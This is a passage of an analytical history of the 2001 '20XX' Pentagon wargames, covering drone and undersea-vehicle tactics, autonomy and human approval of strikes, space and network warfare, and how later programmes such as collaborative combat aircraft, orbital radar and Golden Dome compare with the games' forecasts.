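Players also used drones in pairs to make the enemy reveal itself. One drone, the "hunter", was cheap and easy to detect, and imitated the radar signature of a valuable aircraft. If an enemy fighter or missile battery switched on its radar or fired, a stealthy "killer" drone waiting nearby attacked it.

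The same trick worked under water. An unmanned undersea vehicle (UUV) would travel well away from its parent submarine and play the sound of another submarine, or just of a dropped wrench. If an enemy submarine responded, a second UUV would attack it with a short-range torpedo. Alternatively, the first UUV could release a buoy to tell aircraft where to search.

In a related tactic, the "missile sponge", Blue used large numbers of decoys to make the competitor waste missiles and expose its launchers. If the competitor suspected a trick, it could hold its fire, but it then risked letting real aircraft through. Decoys were therefore useful even when they did not fool the competitor completely, provided they cost much less than the missiles fired at them.

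### Entering a defended sea

The most detailed plan for unmanned systems came from Games VIII and IX, in which Blue had to break into the Sea of Okhotsk and the Sea of Japan. The competitor had mined the narrow entrances and laid acoustic sensors on the seabed. Its submarines, coastal missiles and aircraft covered the waters inside.

Blue's attack submarines stayed well outside and sent in long-range UUVs, which mapped the seabed with sonar and looked for mines, cables and sensors. The UUVs usually marked any mine they found with a quiet acoustic beacon and went round it, because an explosion would reveal their presence. They cut the enemy's sensor arrays or moved them so that the enemy would misinterpret the data.

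Once a path was clear, UUVs laid a sensor array just inside the entrance, with strings of underwater microphones up to 2,000 feet long. The array created a small area in which Blue could detect approaching submarines, so its own submarines could enter at reasonable risk. UUVs then went ahead to lay the next array, and the fleet moved forward again. Players called the result a "cascading ASW [anti-submarine warfare] sanctuary."

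With several arrays in place, Blue could search a much larger area. Aircraft would drop explosive charges far away, and the arrays would pick up the sound bouncing off enemy submarines. The echoes would give only approximate positions, which drones and submarines would use to narrow their search.

Players recognised that the plan would probably require undersea communications at least ten times better than those available. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and acoustic modems of the time sent about 5,000 bits a second over five kilometres. One proposal was for UUVs to lay fibre-optic cable as they advanced, with junction boxes that submarines could use as "phone booths". The UUVs would also have to improve. Most of those in service in 2001 had a range of less than 100 kilometres, lasted a day or two at best and needed close human supervision.

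### How much the machines decided

The description of the 20XX regime called drones "highly autonomous" but did not define the term. Vickers and Martinage quote the clearest account of what it might mean, from Colonel Michael Leahy, manager of the real UCAV programme. He expected the aircraft to detect targets, change its route, choose weapons, decide which drone in a group should attack and assess the damage, all "without operator intervention". In a footnote, they quote a Boeing executive who wanted one person to supervise three or four aircraft, with "a human in the loop to get weapon consent".

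The two statements are compatible if a machine prepares an attack and a person approves it. Vickers and Martinage do not say whether the games followed that rule. They thought that microrobots might operate "with little or no human supervision" and perhaps kill enemy personnel, but do not discuss who would authorise this. They mention artificial intelligence only briefly, as one of the technologies that micro drones and UUVs would need.

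They paid a little more attention to mistaken identity, writing that it would be difficult to tell soldiers from civilians in a besieged city. They suggested that better sensors and target-recognition software "might help somewhat", and that small robots or partisans could secretly tag enemy troops. But a tag only records an earlier judgement that someone is an enemy, which could be wrong.

Vickers and Martinage mentioned jamming and poor undersea links as practical obstacles, but gave no general rule for what an armed drone should do if it lost contact. This was a serious omission because the games assumed large numbers of armed drones. Vickers and Martinage did include unmanned operations among the subjects that needed deeper study.

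### What became of the programmes

The first Boeing UCAV, the X-45A, flew in May 2002, close to when Vickers and Martinage expected. They also wanted to put an operational version into service before 2008. Instead, the Pentagon merged the Air Force and Navy projects and then ended the joint programme in 2006. The Navy's X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but the Navy chose an unmanned tanker, the MQ-25, as its next carrier drone.

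The Air Force returned to the idea with its "collaborative combat aircraft", two of which, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. They are meant to accompany crewed fighters, whereas the UCAVs in the games often hunted alone for long periods. The warning about the Global Hawk proved correct when Iran shot down a Navy version in 2019.

Vickers and Martinage were also right to doubt Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan for a network of robots and roughly 20-ton vehicles. They called it "very high-risk" and expected either a delay beyond 2010 or a disappointing design. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the program's vehicles in 2009.

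Forecasts for exoskeletons were far too hopeful. DARPA planned to demonstrate a suit in about 2005, and Vickers and Martinage thought that soldiers might have a robust version by 2010 to 2015. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that developers had demonstrated proof-of-concept prototypes (CNAS 2018). In 2019, US Special Operations Command gave up on fielding its complete armoured suit, TALOS. Exoskeletons, the players' favourite infantry weapon, therefore remain largely experimental at the start of the period in which the games are set.

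Vickers and Martinage hoped for UUV prototypes with a range of several hundred kilometres by 2013. UUVs arrived later than that but now have far greater range. Boeing's Orca, which the US Navy first received for testing in 2023, has a planned range of about 6,500 nautical miles (12,000 kilometres). In 2025 Australia ordered dozens of large Ghost Shark UUVs, and China displayed large UUVs in a military parade. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service said its underwater drones had hit a Russian submarine in the port of Novorossiysk, but Russia denied it. These developments support the players' interest in UUVs more than their detailed plan, because attacking a ship in port is much simpler than laying a chain of sensor arrays across a defended sea.

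### Cheap drones and the war in Ukraine

The games anticipated cheap drones. According to Vickers and Martinage, prototype micro air vehicles cost $20,000 to $50,000 each in 2001, but mass production might cut that to between $1,000 and $5,000. DARPA was aiming for a price of about $1,000 for a slightly larger type, if the Army bought 100,000 or more. Vickers and Martinage thought such drones could be cheap enough to issue to individual soldiers.

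In Ukraine, both sides have used drones in numbers far beyond this. Ukrainian manufacturers built more than a million small attack drones in 2024, many for a few hundred dollars each. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. By many estimates, drones were causing most casualties at the front by 2025. Artillery, which had largely disappeared from the imagined battlefield, remained important.

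The players gave cheap drones a much smaller role than they have had in the war in Ukraine. Their micro drones mostly scouted for American infantry, and armed versions helped inside buildings. Large, costly stealth aircraft did most of the killing from the air. The closest the players came to anticipating the war in Ukraine was perhaps the footnote about filling the UAV tender with expendable munitions. In June 2025 Ukraine did something similar on land, hiding 117 small drones in trucks and launching them at bomber bases deep inside Russia.

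The imagined opponent may explain part of the difference. Cheap, short-range drones could not cross the Pacific by themselves, so they were of little use to an American force 3,000 miles away. But the games also underestimated what such drones could do to soldiers on the ground. A drone that costs less than a rifle might spot a team in exoskeletons that satellites had missed.

The war in Ukraine has also made loss of communications an everyday problem. Jamming became so effective that both armies began to fly drones trailing fibre-optic cable, which Game IX's defenders might have used to protect their network. Some drones now carry software that can complete an attack after the pilot loses the signal, so their makers have had to answer the question that the 2001 report left open.

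### From 20XX to 20YY

In January 2014 Robert Work, a former Under Secretary of the Navy, and Shawn Brimley published *20YY*, the first report of a new multiyear CNAS programme on robotic warfare (CNAS 2014). *20YY* argued that guided weapons were spreading to many countries and armed groups, and that war would change again as autonomous machines became central to it (Work and Brimley 2014).

*20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* describes Vickers's 1993 paper and the 20XX series at length, and explains the name 20YY as "taking a cue from the 20XX Future Warfare games". It also identifies China's network of sensors and missiles as the kind of threat that the games had envisioned.

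However, Work and Brimley misdescribed an important part of the series by presenting its three fixed assumptions, about nuclear weapons, offence and stealth, as something that players and observers had "concluded" by the end. A reader who knows the games only from *20YY* would think that nine rounds of play had produced evidence for these assumptions.

Work and Brimley went well beyond the games by proposing to build large numbers of cheap, expendable drones that could overwhelm a defence at a favourable cost. A swarm could survive the loss of many of its drones. To show why cost mattered, they gave the example of a defender firing two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each, at a single ballistic missile. They expected commercial companies to drive the technology and warned that irregular fighters could pack small drones with explosives. An article in War on the Rocks about the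 same programme warned that a single terrorist could field a swarm bought off the shelf.

They also discussed questions of control that the 2001 report had barely addressed. They wrote that Pentagon guidelines required a human in the loop for offensive decisions to kill, but they expected fewer cases to need one in the future. They worried that drones could start a crisis by accident, citing a Chinese drone that flew towards the disputed Senkaku Islands in September 2013 and led Japan to scramble fighters. Brimley later tried to distinguish their work from what he called the "RMA-silliness" of the 1990s, stressing that precise weapons make war deadlier.

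The link is less direct to the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort to use new technology to offset the growing strength of China and Russia. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel gave the task to Work, by then his deputy, in 2014. Hasik wrote in *Joint Force Quarterly* that Work was clearly the originator of the concept and that Work traced his thinking about it to 2012, when he was at the Navy Department.

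Robert Martinage, co-author of the 20XX report, was Deputy Under Secretary of the Navy at that time. In *Toward a New Offset Strategy*, Martinage (2014) proposed a version of the strategy built on American strengths in unmanned systems, stealthy long-range aircraft and undersea warfare. Several of his requests closely resemble those of 2001, including refuelable combat drones for land bases and carriers, a stealthy counterpart to the Global Hawk, and missile containers that a submarine could tow.

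The ideas therefore passed from the games into the later debate through at least one person who had helped to write them down and a report that Work co-wrote. This does not show that the Third Offset originated in the games. Hagel and Work presented it as a successor to two Cold War policies, Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons and Harold Brown's investment in precision weapons and stealth. Work had also spent a year discussing guided weapons with the analyst Barry Watts at CSBA in 2006, and *20YY* draws heavily on Watts's history of the subject.

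## War in space and on information networks

Blue's drones, submarines and scattered soldiers relied on satellites to find targets, communicate and determine their own positions. Red teams often identified this dependence as the American military's greatest weakness. They repeatedly attacked the satellites, hoping to leave Blue "deaf, dumb, and blind".

### Why satellites made good targets

The designers gave the two sides nearly equal forces in space. Both had satellites for observation, communication and navigation, and both had lasers in orbit, beam weapons on the ground and small satellites that could attack other satellites. But Red was fighting close to home, where it could replace satellites with ground radar, land-based drones and cable. Blue was 3,000 miles from home and had fewer substitutes, so equal satellite losses would probably have favoured Red.

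Satellites are also fragile. Vickers and Martinage thought that armouring a satellite against a collision with an interceptor was impractical, and that shooting down the interceptor on its way would be difficult. A laser attack would leave almost no time to react. A small satellite could attack more quietly, through what planners call "proximity operations". It would move alongside its target and jam its radio, cover its solar panels, cut its power cables or nudge it into an unstable orbit.

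In Games II and VII, players suggested ways to limit the damage. The United States could build satellites that were cheaper and more numerous, or smaller and harder to detect, and give them decoys and enough fuel to change orbit occasionally. It could also disguise military satellites as commercial ones, although that would give an enemy reason to suspect every commercial satellite.

People outside these games also feared a "Pearl Harbor in space." General Charles Horner, a former head of US Space Command, had used the phrase, and a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld gave a similar warning in January 2001. Many of the officers on the Red teams had probably heard the argument before they played, so their choice of target is weaker evidence than it looks.

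### Replacements and the "space blockade"

Keeping spare satellites ready for launch, however many, would not help if Red still had its anti-satellite weapons. A rocket is large, hot and easy to track during launch, so Red could shoot down each replacement soon after take-off. This would let Red impose a "space blockade", keeping the use of space for itself.

Vickers and Martinage therefore argued that recovery might depend less on stocks of spare satellites than on still being able to strike the enemy's space weapons. They called this "assured space reconstitution". After Red's first strike, Blue would attack the sensors that tracked new satellites, the orbiting weapons that could hit rockets or launch sites, and Red's anti-satellite weapons. It would launch replacements only after these attacks, perhaps from the submarine that players had proposed in Game II, because Red could destroy a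 fixed launch pad. Long-endurance drones would fill some of the gaps in the meantime.

They suggested three ways to counter-attack. A purpose-built nuclear submarine could carry a laser or another beam weapon. Microsatellites could shadow Red's space weapons before the war and strike on command. A computer attack could disable Red's orbiting lasers long enough to leave them defenseless against a volley of missiles from the ground.

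The plan is hard to reconcile with the rule that nuclear powers' homelands were partial sanctuaries. Some of Red's anti-satellite weapons were ground-based, presumably in its own territory. Vickers and Martinage list these weapons among the targets but don't explain how Blue could hit them under that rule. If Blue left them alone, the blockade would continue.

### The comparison with a nuclear second strike

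Vickers and Martinage thought that recovery in space could rest on an ability to strike back after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. An aggressor gains little from striking first if the other side can still retaliate and soon remove his advantage. But a nuclear force can deter even if only a few warheads would get through, because a few on cities would be a catastrophe. The counter-attack in space has to disarm the enemy. If Red had 20 weapons able to stop a launch and Blue destroyed 18 of them, for example, the remaining two might be enough to keep up the blockade.

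Weapons that can disarm an enemy after he attacks would work even better before he attacks, and he cannot know which use their owner intends. The problem is worst with the microsatellites, which have to wait close to their targets, within reach of Red's own microsatellites, so in a crisis each side would gain by firing first. Vickers and Martinage proposed keeping most of them on the ground in peacetime and putting dozens into orbit with a single rocket when a crisis broke out, but to Red such a launch would look very much like preparation for an attack.

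A submarine is better suited to a second strike because it can hide and wait, but its laser would have to shine up through the densest part of the atmosphere, and the boat might reveal itself by firing. A secret computer attack would deter only those who already believed in it, because Blue could not demonstrate it in advance without helping Red find a counter.

The case for reconstitution also leaves out debris. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026), anti-satellite tests by the United States, Russia, China and India have produced 6,904 catalogued fragments, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. Missile volleys in a war could leave far more, in the orbits that replacement satellites would need.

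### How the players' preferences changed

In the early games, players thought highly of space-based lasers, which seemed able to destroy ballistic missiles while their engines were still burning and to attack enemy satellites. Players later lost interest, pointing out that an enemy could protect its missiles in several ways and that each laser was so large and expensive that it was itself an excellent target. Vickers and Martinage record few other cases of players turning against a system the designers had supplied.

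The players' favourite was a constellation of radar satellites that could follow moving vehicles, ships and aircraft day or night, in any weather. Vickers and Martinage called it the "crown jewel" of the American sensor network. They estimated that about two dozen satellites could watch critical areas almost continuously, although the designers had not yet settled the number. In 2001 the Air Force tracked vehicles with JSTARS, a radar aircraft built on the Boeing 707, which needed a nearby base, a rested crew and permission to fly over other countries. Mountains and tall buildings would also block less of an orbiting radar's view.

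Vickers and Martinage expected the constellation of two dozen radar satellites to survive better than a large aircraft. They may be right, but that is a low standard in a game that Red begins by shooting at satellites. The radar satellites would be tempting targets for the same reason the lasers were.

For attacks on the ground, players were unenthusiastic about satellites that dropped inert guided projectiles. They preferred space planes, which could strike as quickly without the cost and the legal and political trouble of keeping weapons permanently in orbit. A space plane's path would also be harder to predict than a satellite's, because the plane could take countless routes.

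### Six vehicles and 360 targets

Vickers and Martinage thought that the only practical version within the next decade or so was the Smart Hypersonic Vehicle, an unmanned, reusable rocket that would take off and land vertically without going into orbit. It would release re-entry bodies that could glide to targets halfway around the world within tens of minutes. Each vehicle could carry ten of these, and each re-entry body could carry six small powered munitions. Six vehicles could therefore attack

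6 × 10 × 6 = 360 targets

in one sortie, then return, rearm and fly again within hours.

This total is a count of munitions, and it would fall to about 262 if only 90 per cent each of the rockets, re-entry bodies and munitions worked, before any allowance for enemy defences. It is also based on the smallest weapon. The total would be 180 with the alternative load of three small bombs in each re-entry body, and 60 if each body served as a single projectile against a buried bunker.

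Blue would also have to find the targets, and a missile launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can move 30 kilometres in half an hour. Vickers and Martinage suggested that drones or radar satellites could supply the positions, but Red would be attacking the satellites. Each sortie would use up 60 re-entry bodies, and the calculation leaves out their price. It also leaves out the chance that Red would mistake six large rockets for a nuclear attack, which is a serious omission because the fear of nuclear war limited everything else in the games.

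Vickers and Martinage said that the DC-X, an experimental rocket that flew between 1993 and 1996, had already proved the main technologies. The DC-X never climbed much above three kilometres. They based their estimate that a prototype could enter service within the decade on a conversation with an Air Force lieutenant colonel and on his briefing.

No such weapon entered service. In 2004 Congress restricted work on arming the re-entry body, partly because another country might mistake its launch for a nuclear one. The Pentagon lost contact with both test vehicles of a successor design, one in 2010 and the other in 2011. Vertical landing did succeed in commercial rocketry, where SpaceX first landed a Falcon 9 booster after an orbital launch in December 2015.

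### Attacks on computers and networks

The designers gave both sides equal capabilities in information warfare. Each had specialists in network attack, microwave weapons, and communication networks that could repair themselves. This kept the games simple, but it removed a difficulty that Vickers and Martinage themselves considered fundamental. A handful of programmers in a small office could develop information weapons. Without a well-placed spy, a rival might learn almost nothing about them until they were used, so a real commander could not be sure that the two sides were equal.

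The enemy's network would be just as hard to assess, because nobody could see the links between its scattered and constantly changing parts. Vickers and Martinage proposed "strategic learning operations", in which commanders would probe the enemy's defences, physically and by computer, to learn how his systems were connected and how his forces usually responded. They would then use the results in simulations to compare plans. Some weak points might last only seconds, so a commander might have to exploit them at once.

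An opponent who noticed the probing could change his behaviour to mislead the side doing it. He might also mistake a probe for the start of an attack. Vickers and Martinage expected milder probing to become routine in peacetime, which would give both sides practice at telling probes from attacks but little certainty.

They also described "reversible force", in which an attacker would disable a country's power supply or government computers, then offer the code to restore them if the government met his demands. He could increase or relieve the pressure as talks went on. But such a weapon may stop working once the victim has seen it or somebody independently finds a defence, so a state with a temporary advantage would be tempted to use it soon.

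An attack that is reversible in principle may still do damage that the attacker cannot quickly undo. In May 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline paid criminal hackers about $4.4 million for a tool to unlock its computers, but the tool worked so slowly that the company relied on its own backups.

Vickers and Martinage admitted that the games had not explored the trade-offs between capabilities in information or biological warfare in any depth. They recommended more spending on offensive computer weapons but could not say which, because the subject was classified.

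### Radar satellites after Discoverer II

The Pentagon had begun work on radar satellites in 1998 under the name Discoverer II. Congress cut $68.5 million from the $108.5 million requested for fiscal year 2000. The next year it effectively ended the programme by granting only $30 million of the $130 million requested, all of it for radar technology. Vickers and Martinage wanted the money restored, and the Air Force thought it could have a full constellation by 2013. A successor programme, Space Radar, ended in 2008 without launching a satellite.

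The idea has returned in the 2020s. *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* (Albon, 2025) reported a plan to launch the first satellites for tracking ground vehicles within a year. In May 2026, after JSTARS had retired, DefenseScoop (2026) described that constellation as still in research and development. Tracking aircraft from orbit has moved faster. The Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* announced a $4.16 billion agreement with SpaceX, and the defence news site TWZ noted that the Space Force now expected a constellation by 2028, although officials had earlier spoken of the 2030s. One reason for the move to orbit is that radar aircraft have become too vulnerable, which was also part of the argument in 2001. The players seem to have chosen well, although their favourite system is about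 15 years behind the Air Force's original timetable.

### Weapons in orbit and very large constellations

Vickers and Martinage also wanted faster work on manoeuvring microsatellites. The two experiments they described, XSS-10 and XSS-11, flew in 2003 and 2005, each about a year late. China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile in January 2007, and the log of OSD Net Assessment lists a Hudson Institute study of China's space "surprise" that June. Chinese satellites have since carried out increasingly sophisticated close approaches in geosynchronous orbit, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*

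The United States has become more open about its own space weapons. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that the Space Force was deploying three electronic jammers against satellites. In August General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that American forces needed destructive weapons as well as jammers (Breaking Defense, 2026). SatNews published *U.S. Space Force Deploys On-Orbit Space Control Weapons* (2026) in September.

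The games did not account for how many satellites private companies would launch. Players had wanted cheaper satellites in greater numbers, but SpaceX's Starlink alone now has more than 10,000. A few interceptors or stalking microsatellites could not easily disable a network that large, so an attack that would have crippled the 20XX forces might now do limited harm. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network. Ukraine soon turned to Starlink and recovered using satellites already in orbit.

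Having many satellites does not protect a constellation against every attack. Jamming can cut off users without damaging a satellite, and a nuclear explosion in orbit could damage many satellites at once. *Space combat was 'critical to mission success' in US war in Iran* reports that General Chance Saltzman, then head of the Space Force, included nuclear-capable anti-satellite weapons among current threats. Whiting has made countering large low-orbit constellations one of his top two priorities for 2029 to 2033.

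The Space Force has also practised replacing satellites quickly. In September 2023 a small rocket put its VICTUS NOX satellite into orbit 27 hours after the launch order, and Defense Daily's *VICTUS NOX Success Supports 2026 Goal For Tactically Responsive Space Operations* quoted an official who thought the processes and technology were ready. But the rocket launched from Vandenberg in California, a fixed site whose location is well known. The exercise tested speed, which the 20XX players had considered the smaller part of the problem.

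### The return of missile defence in orbit

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), and flight tests will begin in 2027. The programme's first stage, due by 2028, will mainly connect existing defences. A second, due by 2035, is to include directed-energy weapons, such as lasers. The general in charge puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a larger system that fully met the president's order.

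Unlike the lasers in the games, the planned interceptors would ram missiles. They would also be small and numerous, which partly answers the players' complaint that each laser was too valuable a target. The complaint about countermeasures still applies. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) judges that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective ones. It also calculates that a constellation would need from several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending on the threat, and that the United States would have to keep replacing them as they fell out of orbit.
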